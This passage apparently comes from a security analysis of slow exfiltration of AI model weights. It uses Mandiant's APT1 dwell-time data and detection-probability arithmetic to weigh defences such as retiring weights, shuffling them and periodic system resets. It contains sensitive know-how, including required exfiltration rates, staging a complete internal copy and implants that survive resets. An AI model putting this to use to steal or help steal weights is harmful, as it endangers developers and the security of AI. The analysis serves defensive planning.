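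According to Mandiant, the group kept its access to a victim for 356 days on average and 1,764 days in the longest case. The average covers only the 91 victims for which Mandiant knew the last date of activity. The true average was probably longer, because this figure leaves out ongoing intrusions and, Mandiant says, lost evidence often hid how early an intrusion had begun. If these intrusions had faced a constant daily risk of ending, a 356-day average implies a risk of about 0.28% a day, and a ten-month theft would have had a 43% chance of finishing. At 4.8% a day, the chance would have been about three in ten million.

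The victims' alarms hardly responded to how much data was stolen. Mandiant found that the victims' existing monitoring "rarely records or identifies the data theft". This means k in the formula was close to zero, and the thieves could have gone much faster without adding much to the risk of detection. They came back periodically to collect new material, such as recent emails and test results, which may explain their slow average pace better than caution does.

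APT1 shows that a slow theft of this size can succeed against an organisation that doesn't watch its outgoing traffic. It is weaker evidence about AI developers today, who have had more than a decade to learn from such cases and know which files a spy is likely to want. The stolen data also differed from model weights, because if the theft had been discovered early, the group could still have used the files it had already taken.

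### When the weights change or the thief loses access

A slow theft can also fail undetected, because the developer may replace the model before the last piece has left. If the developer retires the weights after 90 days and deletes the old copies or moves them offline, the thief has to average at least 4 megabits per second to send a 4-terabyte file in time. The 188-day theft in Brown and colleagues' calculation would have sent less than half of the compressed file by then.

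The thief could avoid this by first making a complete copy somewhere else in the victim's network. But a defender can search for a hidden file of several terabytes, and making the copy requires a large internal transfer that the developer may notice.

Small revisions may not protect a model as well as a complete replacement. If a developer trains the same model a little further, most weights probably change only slightly, and pieces stolen before and after the update may still work together. Deliberately shuffling the weights may not be enough either. Brown and colleagues tested a defence of this kind and concluded that it isn't enough by itself, because a capable thief can undo the changes. They recovered one layer of a small model with few resources, but recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so undoing the defence may still take a thief time and computing power.

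The intruder may also lose access by accident, when an employee changes a password or an engineer reinstalls a server. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) studies a defender who resets the system at regular intervals without knowing whether anyone has broken in. Each reset reduces the attacker's control but may not eliminate it, and the attacker immediately starts to rebuild. A reset can't recover data that has already leaked.

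If a developer resets its systems every 30 days and the thief needs ten days to get back to the weights each time, the thief can send data on only two days out of three. A theft that needs 188 days of sending then takes about 281 days. At a 0.57% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success falls from 34% to 20%. If each of nine returns also carried a 10% chance of discovery, it would fall to about 8%.

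Resets also burden the defender with downtime and the work of issuing new passwords and keys. In the model that Farhang and Grossklags analyse, the defender resets less often when this burden is greater, and more frequent resets become worthwhile when an attacker can take over the system faster.

Resets help much less if the intruder's way in survives them. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and the usual clean-up after an intrusion, so a monthly reset of the servers might not interrupt such a theft. The reset would also have to include the network appliances where BRICKSTORM hides. Each reset helps more if the developer replaces the weights at the same time, because a thief who gets back in can't continue the transfer from where it stopped.
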